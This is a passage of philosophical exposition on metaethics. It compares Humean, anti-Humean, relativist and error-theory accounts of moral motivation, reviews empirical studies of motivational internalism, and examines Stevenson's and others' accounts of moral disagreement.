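Thomas Nagel, McDowell, Jonathan Dancy and Russ Shafer-Landau all reject the Humean theory. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel modelled moral motivation on prudence. A woman who realises that she will need money in old age can start saving because of that realisation. If we then say that she wants to provide for her future, she has this desire because she saw the reason to save. Dancy treats moral beliefs as states that motivate by themselves. McDowell claims this only for the moral beliefs of a virtuous person, which are part of a complete understanding of her situation and of how to live. These anti-Humeans all explain a failure of motivation as a failure of understanding.

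Humeans object that two people can both believe they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, yet only one feels inclined to donate. Anti-Humeans answer that the other person must have different beliefs elsewhere, or stronger motives that get in the way. Shafer-Landau also offers a positive example, in which a student convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, starts law school, finds the work dull and drops out after a summer of carpentry. If she never wanted to be a lawyer, her false belief that she did seems to have led her to enrol. The example isn't very persuasive, because she may have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what it involved, or may have wanted to please her parents.

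Anti-Humeans have a better answer to the argument from the two lists, which seems to rule out any state of mind that is both a belief and a desire. Margaret Little pointed out that a single state could fit the world in one respect and be directed at changing it in another. On her account, the virtuous person has a single state that is both the belief that an outcome *ought to be promoted* and the desire for that outcome. This shows that such states are possible, though not that anybody has one.

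Shafer-Landau rejects two of Smith's claims. He thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, but that exhaustion, severe depression or overwhelming contrary impulses can prevent them from doing so. He therefore counts as an externalist too.

On these views the sincere endorser has a false moral belief, and that belief may itself move her to kill. Shafer-Landau holds that moral properties are not identical with natural ones, even if natural facts wholly constitute them. The endorser could therefore know every natural fact about murder and still miss its wrongness, which makes her case easier for him than for Railton. By McDowell's standard, she would lack the virtuous person's understanding, because she knows what the victims suffer but doesn't see it as a reason to spare them. She will say that we are the ones who fail to understand, and anti-Humeans need more than a theory of motivation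 to show that she is wrong.

### Speaker relativism

Gilbert Harman and James Dreier keep the idea that moral judgements are beliefs but deny that they concern an objective matter of fact. For these speaker relativists, the truth of a moral judgement depends partly on the attitudes of the person who makes it. This need not be subjectivism as Ayer understood it. When a woman in Lisbon says "It's noon", the truth of her remark depends on her time zone, but she isn't talking about time zones. In the same way, a speaker's attitudes could settle which standard she is applying when she says "wrong" without being what she is talking about. (Some critics argue that expressivism collapses into a form of subjectivism, so the boundaries here are disputed.)

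Relativism makes the link between moral judgement and motivation unsurprising, because a speaker's standard comes from her own attitudes. Dreier claims that the link holds only for psychologically normal people. Millar (2005) argues in *Making Moral Judgements* that building motivation into the content of moral judgements does not make the link necessary. One reason to agree is that people can be wrong about their own attitudes. A man may believe that an act meets the standard he cares about when he no longer cares about that standard.

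The relativist holds that the sincere endorser of murder has made no mistake. Her attitudes favour murder, they are consistent and they don't depend on any factual error, so her judgement is true by the standard she applies. "Murder is wrong" is also true by our standard when the rest of us say it, but we can't add that what she said was false. An emotivist such as Ayer grants her less, since he would deny that the moral part of her remark was true.

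On Harman's version, as Smith explains it, when I say that you have a moral obligation to do something, I imply that doing it accords with cooperative intentions that we share, or that our desires commit us to sharing. If the endorser shares no such intentions with us, we can't truly say that she is morally obliged not to kill. Harman accepted this. His example in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has only contempt for people outside his criminal "family". Harman thought it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill his next victim, though we could still judge him a criminal and an enemy. Smith thinks it plainly false that powerful, selfish people have no moral obligations, and most people would agree with him.

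### Error theory

J. L. Mackie agreed with realists that moral judgements are beliefs about objective values, but argued in *Ethics* (1977) that there are no such values. He used Plato's Form of the Good to illustrate what they would have to be like. Anyone who knew that a thing was good would thereby know to pursue it and be moved to do so, as if it had "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. He thought nothing in the world is like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation compares moral talk, on this theory, to talk about unicorns. People who described unicorns were making genuine claims, but false ones, because there are no unicorns.

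Alexander Miller and Seth Whittington complained in 2023 that Smith's three claims leave no clear place for this view. Smith replies that he and the error theorist can both analyse moral judgements as beliefs about reasons that apply to all agents, whatever those agents want, but disagree over whether any such reasons exist. He finds Mackie's remarks about motivation murky, since Mackie sometimes seems to mean that a moral property would move anyone who recognised it, and sometimes that it would give everyone a reason. Even on the first reading, a false belief in such a property need not move anyone.

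On Mackie's view, the sincere endorser is mistaken because she thinks murder has a property that nothing has. But people who say that murder is wrong make the same mistake. Mackie did not want people to stop making moral judgements, because he thought that some of them help groups gain the benefits of cooperation. Approval of murder would do badly by that practical standard, but this doesn't show that it is mistaken, since many true beliefs might do badly too.

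### The positions compared

Theories that combine belief and attitude, such as Copp's, don't fit neatly into any of these groups. The main positions compare as follows.

| Position | Is motivation guaranteed? | Is the sincere endorser mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotivism | Yes, because making the judgement consists in having the attitude | No. The moral part of her remark states nothing, though others can condemn her for it |
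| Externalist realism | No. It depends on a further desire, which most people have | Yes. Murder fails an objective standard, such as equal concern for everyone's interests |
| Rationalism | Only in so far as the person is rational | Yes. She is wrong about what everyone has reason to do |
| Anti-Humean cognitivism | Its defenders differ: McDowell says yes for the virtuous, while Shafer-Landau says no | Yes. She has a false moral belief, even if she knows every natural fact |
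| Speaker relativism | Only for psychologically normal people, according to Dreier | No. Her judgement is true by the standard that her own attitudes set |
| Error theory | No. On one reading of Mackie, recognising a moral property would motivate, but there are no such properties | Yes, but so is everyone who says that murder is wrong |

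## Whether moral judgements always motivate

If emotivism is true, making a moral judgement partly consists in having a motive. This counts in the theory's favour only if people never make the judgement without the motive. That claim covers every possible person, so one genuine case of someone who thinks an act wrong but has no inclination to avoid it would refute the claim. But the claim requires only *some* motivation, so a man who thinks he ought to stop smoking, struggles, and lights a cigarette anyway is not a counterexample.

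Externalists cite the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but isn't motivated by them. In Svavarsdóttir's 1999 example, a man called Patrick could help a victim of political persecution at almost no risk to himself. A woman who has taken real risks for such people tells him that he has a moral obligation to help. Patrick readily agrees but says he can't be bothered. When she points out how little trouble it would be, he answers that the trouble isn't the issue and that he just doesn't care about such things. Later he shows no regret. Svavarsdóttir argues that we should take seriously the possibility that Patrick believes he has the obligation and is indifferent to it. Brink adds that "Why should I care about my moral obligations?" seems an intelligible question. Someone who asks it normally accepts that he has moral obligations, and if accepting this always involved caring about them, the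 question would rest on a confusion.

An internalist can insist that Patrick, as described, is impossible, but then has to explain what Patrick is doing when he agrees.

### Moral words in inverted commas

Hare argued that such people use moral words in "inverted commas". A traveller might write that "justice" in a certain town involves many public beatings, meaning what the townspeople call justice. Patrick may likewise mean only that most people would call helping an obligation. Faraci and McPherson apply the idea to Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* who holds that justice is whatever serves the powerful, and who isn't moved by it. If he is talking about what other people call justice, his indifference doesn't count against internalism, because he hasn't made a judgement of his own.

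People do talk like this, and Ayer had already set aside a similar use of moral words as a matter for sociology. But the explanation fits some unmoved speakers badly. Faraci and McPherson mention a kind of person every vegan philosopher meets, who says he is convinced he ought to be vegan but just isn't motivated. If nearly everyone around him eats meat, he can hardly be reporting what most people call wrong. He could be reporting what vegans call wrong, but then it is strange that he says he is convinced. He may have some faint motive, though, so he isn't a clear example of an amoralist either. The explanation also risks being circular, because if Patrick's indifference is our only reason for reading inverted commas into his remark, we have assumed internalism in order to defend it.

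### Depression and faded feeling

Michael Stocker raised a different sort of case in 1979. A deeply depressed person may still think he ought to help a friend but no longer care. He isn't cynical about morality, and he used to act on such judgements, so it is harder to say that he is only reporting other people's opinions.

One reply is that the depressed person has a motive too weak for even him to notice. This is possible, but claiming it of every depressed person requires evidence beyond the theory. Michael Cholbi (2011) offered some, arguing from studies of depression that the illness typically leaves moral motivation in place. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund (2013) accept that he may be right about the facts. But they answer that if internalism is a claim about what the concept of moral judgement allows, it matters only whether we can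 coherently conceive of a depressed person who makes a moral judgement without being moved by it.

Blanshard objects to emotivism by imagining that we find a rabbit that has died painfully in a trap, and say with some emotion that its suffering was a bad thing. A week later we say so again, but no longer feel the emotion. We seem to have repeated ourselves, yet if the first remark only expressed a feeling, the second can't mean the same.

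An emotivist can answer that attitudes are not felt emotions, since a father still loves his children while he is asleep. Stevenson defined an attitude as a disposition to assist or hinder its object, and somebody who feels nothing about the rabbit a week later may still be disposed to free the next one. This seems a good answer to Blanshard, though it makes Ayer's comparison with a tone of horror less apt, since a calm remark can express a disposition as well as an outburst can.

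The answer has a further problem, because circumstances can prevent a disposition from showing itself. A vase packed safely in a box is still fragile, although it won't break if the box falls. Depression might mask a person's disapproval in the same way. Faraci and McPherson point out the irony that if moral judgements are dispositions of this kind, the claim that they always motivate is false even if emotivism is true. The emotivist can accommodate the depressed person only by giving up that claim. Patrick's case remains difficult, because nothing in his story would mask his disapproval. If an emotivist says that Patrick disapproves of his own inaction but that something permanently hides this, it is hard to see how his condition differs from not disapproving at all.

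### Links that allow exceptions

Many internalists therefore make a weaker claim. Some say that a moral judgement necessarily motivates anyone who is rational. Here "rational" has to mean only that the person's attitudes are coherent, unlike those of somebody who believes both that a shop is open and that it is shut. If it meant responding to the reasons that actually exist, we would learn something about rationality from the claim but little about moral judgement. The depressed person seems to be irrational in this limited sense. He also fails to do what he thinks would make him feel better, so his motives no longer fit his own view of his situation.

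Emotivists have trouble explaining this link. Suppose that judging stealing wrong is just being inclined against it. A woman without that inclination then hasn't made the judgement, so her lack of inclination doesn't conflict with anything she thinks and isn't irrational. To allow for irrationality here, the emotivist must say that she can have the attitude without the motive, perhaps because something masks the attitude. But masking an attitude is often rational, as in Faraci and McPherson's example of someone who feels angry but controls what the anger disposes him to do. A cognitivist like Smith can explain the irrationality more easily, by saying that the woman's desires don't match her belief about what she would want if she were fully rational.

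The emotivist's best resource may be an idea from Michael Ridge. A general plan, such as to exercise more, is not a belief, and it usually but not always motivates. Someone who keeps the plan but never feels any motivation to exercise seems incoherent. If moral judgements resemble plans, a non-cognitivist could perhaps explain why ignoring them is irrational. However, that theory would be different from one based on cheering and booing.

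Another proposal is that moral judgements motivate people who are in a normal condition, where "normal" doesn't just mean being like most people. A man who grew up without moral concepts might join a society that has them and learn to say "ought" in the right places, yet never feel any motivation to do what he says he ought to do. We may well suspect that by "ought" he only means what others call obligatory. We are readier to credit the depressed person with a real judgement, because his moral judgements used to motivate him. The proposal handles many examples well, but its defenders need to explain what "normal" means without simply listing the cases in which motivation fails. It also helps the emotivist only if the attitude is still present, though hidden, in every abnormal condition, and some conditions might remove the attitude and leave the judgement.

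The weakest proposal links moral judgement to motivation only at the level of whole communities. Faraci and McPherson imagine a planet whose inhabitants speak a language just like English and often say that they "ought" to save the dying and care for their children, but are never moved by it. Some philosophers deny that these people have moral concepts at all. A community-wide link allows for any number of people like Patrick, so long as they live among people who do care. However, emotivism is a theory about the state of mind of each person who judges, and we can learn little about Patrick's from a fact about his neighbours. Faraci and McPherson also suggest that we might distrust the example because a society that didn't care about cooperation or close relationships would probably never have developed a vocabulary for keeping track of them.

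Even if moral judgements always motivated, this might support emotivism less than emotivists hope. Faraci and McPherson illustrate this point, which they credit to Jon Tresan, by defining a "Tuesday belief" as any belief someone holds on a Tuesday. People necessarily have Tuesday beliefs only on Tuesdays, but this needs no psychological explanation. Perhaps we likewise call certain ordinary beliefs "moral judgements" only when a motive accompanies them. The link between judgement and motive would then be necessary, but the judgements would still be beliefs.

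### Apologies, and Woods's test

Emotivists could also respond to the Patrick case with Richard Joyce's comparison to apologies. Just as people can apologise without feeling regret, Patrick might express disapproval of his inaction without feeling any. This response preserves the emotivist account of moral language but loses emotivism's advantage in explaining motivation, since words that can express an attitude the speaker lacks don't guarantee a motive. It also makes Patrick insincere, whereas Svavarsdóttir meant him to say what he thinks.

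Millar tries to avoid this result by changing what sincerity requires. On his view, a depressed woman can sincerely judge that she ought to do something so long as she holds herself and others to account for it. She can do that only if she is generally capable of reactions such as resentment and guilt. This fits many depressed people, but it helps less with someone who lacks those reactions altogether. Millar, who thinks moral judgements also state facts, concedes that a moral *belief* without motivation is logically possible.

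If "wrong" does express disapproval by convention, we should be able to detect this in how sentences sound. Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, proposes a test based on a remark of Moore's. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds incoherent, although both halves could be true, while "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it" sounds fine. The usual explanation is that when I assert that it is raining, I commit myself to believing it without saying that I do, and the second half of the sentence withdraws that commitment.

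Expressivists often rely on this connection. They say "Murder is wrong" doesn't just mean "I disapprove of murder", because it expresses disapproval exactly as "It is raining" expresses a belief. If so, denying the disapproval should sound as bad as denying the belief. Woods confirms that this test works for expressions that state nothing, since "Go Red Sox! I don't support the Red Sox" is incoherent. But he finds no such incoherence in "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it." He says we wouldn't trust the speaker, but we would know what they meant. By contrast, "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong" is as bad as Moore's sentence.

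Some philosophers find Woods's example slightly paradoxical. He replies that the paradox should be as strong as in Moore's, and that a weaker oddity has a simpler explanation. People who call something wrong usually disapprove of it, so we infer that this speaker does too. He also doesn't think an inverted-commas reading explains the difference, because "delicious" has such a reading too, yet "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" sounds wrong unless the context suggests that reading.

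Toppinen (2014), in a reply with the same main title, accepts that Woods's sentence is easier to make sense of than Moore's but attributes this to the flexibility of "wrong". People often use the word to describe the standards of their society, or standards they once held, and listeners naturally interpret it this way when a speaker disowns the attitude. Some of his ethics students find it hard to see what else "wrong" could mean. "Delicious" has fewer uses of this kind, so the broccoli sentence is harder to make sense of. Once he rules out the descriptive readings, Toppinen finds it incoherent to say that murder is wrong, in a sense that implies weighty reasons against it, and then to add that one isn't against it in any way.

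In *Expressivism Worth the Name*, Woods objects that "wrong" isn't ambiguous in the way this reply might suggest, so its moral and non-moral uses need to be reasonably similar. Toppinen's revised sentence is also weaker evidence for expressivism than he supposes. A rationalist would expect it to sound odd too, because a person who admits that there are weighty reasons against murder but has nothing against murder seems irrational. And the test depends on how a few sentences sound to philosophers, who don't entirely agree. Still, the test weakens the simple claim that moral statements express disapproval just as other statements express belief. Emotivists need either a looser connection between moral statements and disapproval or an independent reason to set the descriptive uses of "wrong" aside.

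### Patients and prisoners

Patrick is invented, but some philosophers think neurologists have met people like him. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. She argues that they have normal moral beliefs but no inclination to act on them, which makes them "walking counterexamples" to any form of internalism strong enough to be interesting.

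The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied such patients. The best known, EVR, was a successful professional with a wife and two children until surgeons removed part of his frontal lobes. His intelligence remained high, and he could still say what one ought to do in difficult social situations. But he couldn't hold a job, divorced twice, and needed two hours to get ready for work in the morning. Saver and Damasio's 1991 report on preserved social knowledge covered a single patient, so it is limited evidence for a general claim.

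In 2006 Cholbi denied that these patients have the moral beliefs they profess. He suggested that they may reason only hypothetically, accepting that *if* enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that either is wrong. He also argued that they are poor at attributing beliefs to other people, and so are unreliable about their own. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) replies that if they reasoned only hypothetically, they could not say whether selling human beings is wrong, but they give the same answers as everyone else. The patients do badly on tests of recognising a faux pas, which require a sense of how others feel, but they pass the standard tests of understanding that another person has a false belief.

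Roskies thinks that people need this region of the brain to acquire moral concepts, though not to keep them. Damage in early childhood prevents moral learning, while damage in adulthood disconnects moral thought from emotion and motivation. She compares people damaged in adulthood to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of facts but keep their old ones. Nobody doubts that people with hippocampal damage believe what they remember. If she is right, moral belief motivates us because of how our brains happen to be connected, and the link is not necessary.

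Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, objects that the patients' problem extends beyond morality. In one experiment, people choose cards from four packs, two of which offer large wins and even larger penalties. Healthy players learn to avoid those two, while the patients keep preferring them. The patients neglect their own interests as well as other people's. Jasser concludes that internalists should focus on judgements of what one ought to do all things considered, and notes that she has seen no clinical accounts in which patients use the word "ought".

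This doesn't rescue the strict link. If a man sincerely judges that stealing is wrong and isn't moved, the link fails, even if he is equally unmoved by the thought that he should look after himself. It does support the view that motivation fails when something has gone wrong with a person's practical thinking in general. The more serious weakness in Roskies's case is that internalism requires only that a patient have some motive. Losing at cards and mismanaging a career show that his motives are weak or badly organised, not that he has none.

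Psychopathic offenders raise the opposite problem. They are often plainly indifferent, but it is unclear whether they make moral judgements. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He asked about moral offences, such as hitting another child, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it and that talking wouldn't. The psychopaths didn't draw this distinction. Blair had expected them to say that neither would be wrong, but they said that both would, perhaps because they wanted to look reformed. Internalists can use the result to argue that psychopaths don't really grasp what "wrong" means.

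In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked 109 prisoners to classify offences as moral or conventional. The test used a forced choice, which made it harder for prisoners to create a good impression, because calling everything morally wrong didn't help them. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, although intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did. This undermines the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from other kinds. But it doesn't show that they make moral judgements of their own, since a prisoner could sort the acts correctly by knowing what other people condemn.

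### What people say about unmoved speakers

If internalism is part of our concept of moral judgement, ordinary speakers should hesitate to say that someone with no motivation to avoid an act thinks it is wrong. Shaun Nichols tested this in 2002 by telling 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. 85% of them said that John really understands that hurting people is wrong.

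Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the experiment word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said yes. They also criticised its design. Someone who doesn't care much about hurting people can still have a slight motive against it, and readers may say that a killer understands because they want to blame him. "Understands" may also be the wrong word, since internalism is about what a person believes.

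Strandberg and Björklund had meanwhile questioned 176 people, nearly all students, about a woman called Anna who watches a programme about famine and has no motivation at all to give money. They asked whether she could still think that she is morally required to give. In the basic story, 76% said yes. When the story added that she was mentally healthy and functioning normally, 79% said yes, the same as when she was deeply depressed. Fewer said yes when she was apathetic (60%) or a psychopath (42%). When the story was about an entire society in which nobody was moved to give, 72% said yes. Critics noted that such people might still act on their other moral judgements, so the researchers ran a further study about a society in which no moral judgement ever moved anyone, and 81% said yes.

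These answers count against the strict link, and also against a link that holds for all normal people. Psychopathy was the only condition for which most people said no, mainly because participants who had never studied philosophy said no by 58 to 31. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that these participants thought a person without empathy could not make any moral judgement, whatever her motives.

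Björnsson and colleagues got different results when they asked what Anna *does* believe. Their Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price, and if she takes the left one, $20 goes to starving children. She classes not taking it as "morally wrong" but has no desire to take it. The researchers varied the explanation across versions of the question, each answered by between 33 and 88 people.

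| Anna's situation | Said she understands that it is wrong | Said she believes that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is tempted by a phone in another colour, struggles, gives in and feels guilty | 85% | 80% |
| She is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| She is egoistic and lacks empathy | 76% | 46% |
| She calls acts wrong only because most people do | 51% | 45% |
| Nothing explains her indifference | 55% | 36% |

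A wish to blame Anna doesn't seem to explain the gap between the columns. Fewer people said she understood that her act was wrong when she shot a hiker than when she chose the wrong phone, and how much blame people thought she deserved for choosing the wrong phone didn't predict their answers.

Björnsson and colleagues conclude that most people probably have an internalist idea of moral belief. They discount many of the yes answers about the Anna who lacks empathy, because people were just as willing to attribute a belief to the Anna who merely follows common usage and hardly makes a moral judgement of her own. But another of their results counts against their conclusion. When asked whether Anna *herself thinks* that her choice is wrong, only 20% said yes about the Anna who follows common usage, against 49% for the one who lacks empathy. About half, then, took the unfeeling Anna to have a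 moral opinion of her own, contrary to Hare's explanation. The stories also had quotation marks around "morally wrong" in describing how Anna classifies acts, which may have encouraged readers to think that she was borrowing other people's words.

The two sets of results are less inconsistent than they look, because people can think it possible to make a moral judgement without being moved by it and still doubt that a particular unmoved woman has made one. Björnsson and colleagues worry that some people took "could" to mean "might, for all we know", and so said no because the judgement seemed unlikely. That might explain some of the "no" answers, but it doesn't explain why three-quarters or more said yes.

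### What the evidence can settle

Internalists claim that a moral judgement without a motive is impossible. Finding people who have both, however many, wouldn't prove this. A single person who had only the judgement would disprove it, but researchers can't identify such a person by observation alone. They must first decide whether the words of EVR or a prisoner express a real moral judgement. Internalists and externalists disagree about what counts as one, and more brain scans alone won't settle that disagreement.

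Surveys bear more directly on the claim that the link is part of our concept, and they give the strict version little support. They don't show what moral judgements are, since ordinary ideas about that may be mistaken, as they were when people thought whales were fish. Jesse Prinz draws a more ambitious conclusion from psychological evidence, that moral judgements *consist* of emotional attitudes. Faraci and McPherson report the three findings he uses: moral thinking goes with heightened emotion, provoking an emotion can change people's moral judgements, and people with emotional deficits judge differently. If Prinz is right, a necessary link with motivation could follow, much as there can be no water without hydrogen because water is H2O. His inference from the findings is the weak point, because emotions could regularly cause moral judgements, or result from them, without being part of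 them.

The evidence best fits a default link between moral judgement and motivation. People expect a moral judgement to bring some motivation, and when it doesn't, they look for an explanation. They readily accept listlessness as an explanation, but without one they are more doubtful that the person has really made a moral judgement. Björnsson and colleagues propose something like this, though their samples were so small that some of the differences in responses to their stories could be due to chance. They add that it isn't obvious how such a loose link could support non-cognitivism.

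Emotivists can explain why moral judgements motivate by default by saying that they are dispositions which illness sometimes masks. Externalists can explain it by the various desires that most people happen to have. Faraci and McPherson think that this also explains why someone who admires veganism may be unmotivated, since her sympathies don't easily reach distant animals. So emotivism offers a good explanation of why moral judgements usually motivate, but there are competing explanations. It follows that someone could sincerely think murder good without being inclined to kill anyone. We might believe her if she were too listless to want anything. If she were energetic and no more drawn to murder than her neighbours, we would have good grounds for doubting that she meant it, but we couldn't rule it out.

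## Whether moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes

When someone sincerely says that murder is good and we answer that it isn't, we seem to disagree with her. In 1912 Moore used such exchanges to argue against subjectivism. If she is only reporting that she approves of murder, and we are only reporting that we don't, both reports can be true and we haven't contradicted each other. In the same way, two people in a draughty room don't contradict each other if one says that she is cold and the other says that he is warm. Moore thought it obvious that people sometimes hold conflicting opinions about whether an act is wrong, so he concluded that moral statements don't just report the speaker's feelings.

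Relativists can answer part of this objection. As Tersman points out in *Moral Disagreement* (2021), they can say that two people who share a moral standard contradict each other when they differ over what it permits. But the sincere endorser of murder doesn't share our standard, so this reply doesn't explain her case.

Ayer recognised that the argument threatened his own theory too. If "Thrift is a virtue" and "Thrift is a vice" don't state propositions, they can't contradict each other. He accepted this and replied that "one really never does dispute about questions of value". He thought that what we call a moral dispute is really about facts. We argue that our opponent has mistaken somebody's motive, misjudged the effects of an act or overlooked special circumstances, and we hope he will share our attitude once he has the facts right. He usually does, because he has usually had the same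 moral upbringing. We can also argue that an act belongs to a type he already condemns. But if he admits all the facts, is consistent and still disagrees, we give up arguing, tell him his moral sense is undeveloped and resort to abuse. Ayer challenged his readers to invent an argument about value that didn't turn out to be about logic or fact.

Many moral disputes do fit this description. For example, people who disagree about the death penalty often argue about whether it deters murderers. But Ayer's account of how such disputes end is strange. Two people who have no facts left to argue about and have started to abuse each other are still disputing, and if they had disagreed only about the facts, it is hard to see why they would still be angry.

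### Stevenson's two kinds of disagreement

Stevenson's better answer was that people can disagree without contradicting each other. In his terms, two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true and at least one of them isn't content to leave the other's belief alone. They disagree in attitude when their attitudes can't both be satisfied and at least one wants the other's attitude to change. In one of his examples, a mother doesn't want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Anyone who overheard them would say they disagreed, even though they don't dispute the facts.

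Moore assumed that two people really disagree only if one denies something the other asserts. Stevenson could reply that when someone calls murder good and we call it bad, each side expresses an attitude that the other wants to change. People can agree or disagree in belief and, separately, in attitude, which gives four combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stevenson illustrates two of them with a pair of medical researchers.

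| | They agree in attitude | They disagree in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| They agree in belief | There may be nothing to dispute | Both think that each of two treatments would cure its disease, but there is money for only one, and they favour different diseases |
| They disagree in belief | Both want to cure a disease, but they differ over whether a treatment would work | A union and a company differ over whether to raise wages, and also over the relevant facts |

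The wage dispute is Stevenson's own example, and he thought most moral disputes were like it. The union wants higher wages and the company doesn't. They may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Stevenson argued that the clash of attitudes determines which facts are relevant and when the dispute is over. A fact is relevant only if it might change someone's attitude, so nobody would bring up a disagreement about what year the factory opened. If the two sides agreed on every figure but the company still opposed the rise, they would still have something to settle. They could stop once both favoured the same wage, even if they never agreed about the cost of living.

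A cognitivist can explain some of this differently. Perhaps the cost of living is relevant because it affects whether the present wage is fair, and the opening date isn't relevant because it doesn't. A settlement also doesn't always end the moral disagreement. A union with an empty strike fund may sign an agreement it still considers unjust. Stevenson can answer that its members accept the wage but still disapprove of it, so a disagreement in attitude continues after the signing. This is reasonable, but it means we can't tell whether a moral dispute is over just by seeing whether people have stopped fighting about what to do.

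Stevenson also thought his theory explained why people of different generations and societies often hold different moral views, since differences in temperament and social pressure would affect attitudes more directly than they affect beliefs. He admitted that differences in belief might explain the variety just as well.

In his 1942 reply to critics, who included Stevenson, Moore conceded that two people might differ over whether an act was right only in the sense that their attitudes clashed, a possibility he had overlooked. He said he was inclined to think that words such as "right" had merely emotive meaning, but also inclined to think they didn't, and that he didn't know which inclination was stronger. According to the Cambridge philosopher A. C. Ewing, Moore later returned to his old view and couldn't imagine what had made him waver. If people can disagree in attitude, Moore's argument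 doesn't refute emotivism, but it doesn't follow that moral disagreement is never a conflict of beliefs.

### Clashes without disagreement

People's desires often clash without any disagreement. Two runners in the same race each want to win, and they can't both succeed, but they needn't disagree about anything. Stevenson's further condition, that at least one person wants the other's attitude to change, seems at first to exclude this case, since neither runner is trying to talk the other out of wanting to win.

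Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, argues that the condition is either too weak or too strong. He adapts a case from Michael Ridge, in which two people want to buy the same apartment and the seller has to choose between them. Each would be disappointed to lose it but wouldn't object, and presumably each would be pleased if the other lost interest. If wanting the other's attitude to change means only preferring it to be different, the buyers meet the condition although they don't seem to disagree about anything. If it means trying to change the other person's mind, or being willing to try, the buyers no longer meet the condition, but neither do many people who really disagree, such as a woman who thinks her neighbour is wrong about euthanasia but has no interest in converting him.

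Disagreements with the dead raise the same problem more sharply. Aristotle defended slavery, and most of us disagree with him, but nobody can change his attitude now. Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, distinguish the activity of disagreeing, which requires a conversation, from the state of being in disagreement. They suggest that being in disagreement with someone may mean being disposed to reject what he has said or would say. We are disposed to reject Aristotle's defence of slavery, though we can't argue with him. An emotivist could accept this suggestion, but she would have to explain what rejecting a moral remark is, and why it involves more than having a desire that conflicts with the speaker's.

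People can also disagree when their attitudes don't clash. In another of Björnsson's examples, one person thinks it would be morally better if a third person did a certain thing, and so prefers that she do it. The other thinks neither course is better and doesn't mind which she takes. No preferences conflict here, yet the two plainly disagree. The emotivist may say that the neutral person opposes the other's preference, or opposes pressing it on anyone, but must then explain what kind of opposition amounts to disagreement. The amoralist creates a further difficulty. If Patrick can sincerely judge that he is obliged to help a victim of persecution without favouring helping at all, he can disagree with someone who denies the obligation even though he has no attitude for hers to clash with.

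### What might turn a clash into a disagreement

Gibbard replaces approval with planning. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he treats the judgement that an act is the thing to do as, roughly, a plan to do it. We can plan for situations we will never be in, such as Caesar's at the Rubicon, and if we decide against crossing in his position, we disagree with him. The runners don't disagree, because each can plan to run her fastest in the other's position as well as her own.

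But our plan for what to do in Caesar's place did nothing to stop Caesar, so it isn't obvious why it conflicts with his. Gibbard answers by comparing other people to our own past selves. When we change our minds about what to do, we reject our earlier decision, and we can treat other people's decisions the same way if we want to think questions through with them. Björnsson objects that this makes disagreement partly a matter of choice. He thinks two people can disagree in judgement even if neither is actively interested in changing the other's mind.

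Ridge's account uses advice instead. Two people disagree about what somebody should do if they would give her incompatible advice when being honest, fully candid and free of hypocrisy. Both would-be buyers might tell the seller to do as she likes, in which case they don't disagree. Nobody has to actually give advice, so the account also applies to Aristotle and to the woman who keeps her views on euthanasia to herself. It applies less well to the person who thinks two courses equally good, since "Do either" doesn't rule out the course that the other person recommends. A cognitivist may also suspect that someone giving candid moral advice is just stating a belief about what the other person ought to do.

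Perhaps moral disagreement requires a clash between attitudes of a particular kind. Allan (2015), in *A Defence of Emotivism*, says that morality concerns our most lasting and considered preferences, which we call values, and not our passing wants. This excludes a preference for one restaurant over another, but not the preference of an athlete who has thought about winning Olympic gold since she was a child. A more important difference is that the athlete doesn't invite her rivals to share her preference, whereas on the emotivist's view, someone who makes a moral statement invites others to share their attitude. Two people who issue conflicting invitations seem to disagree in a way that rival athletes don't.

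Björnsson develops a related idea by looking at how people reject remarks. He proposes that one remark contradicts another if fully accepting the first involves rejecting the second. When one diner says that the soup is really tasty and another answers, "No, it's too salty", they contradict each other in this sense, even if each is judging only by her own taste. To accept the first remark fully, the second diner would have to find the soup tasty herself. What accepting a remark requires can depend on the remark's point. If a small child says that a sauce is tasty, a parent who loves it can answer, "No, dear, it's too spicy", because what matters is how the child will find it.

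On the emotivist's view, anyone who fully accepted the remark that murder is good would likewise come to favour murder, and so would reject our remark that it is bad. This explains why people in a moral dispute take themselves to be denying what the other person says, which Ayer thought they never strictly do. The runners are different, because if one says that she wants to win, the other can accept this completely and still want to win herself. Björnsson's proposal therefore seems the most useful of these to emotivists, although they still need an account of the logic of "not" that explains why nobody can consistently accept both "Murder is good" and "Murder is not good".

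Cognitivists can also treat moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, and Tersman lists Dreier among the relativists who do. If a speaker's moral standard consists in her attitudes, two people can each say something true by their own standards and still disagree, because their attitudes conflict. Dreier therefore shows that the relativist can borrow Stevenson's answer to Moore. He has also argued that relativists and expressivists share the problem of saying when a difference in attitude is a disagreement.

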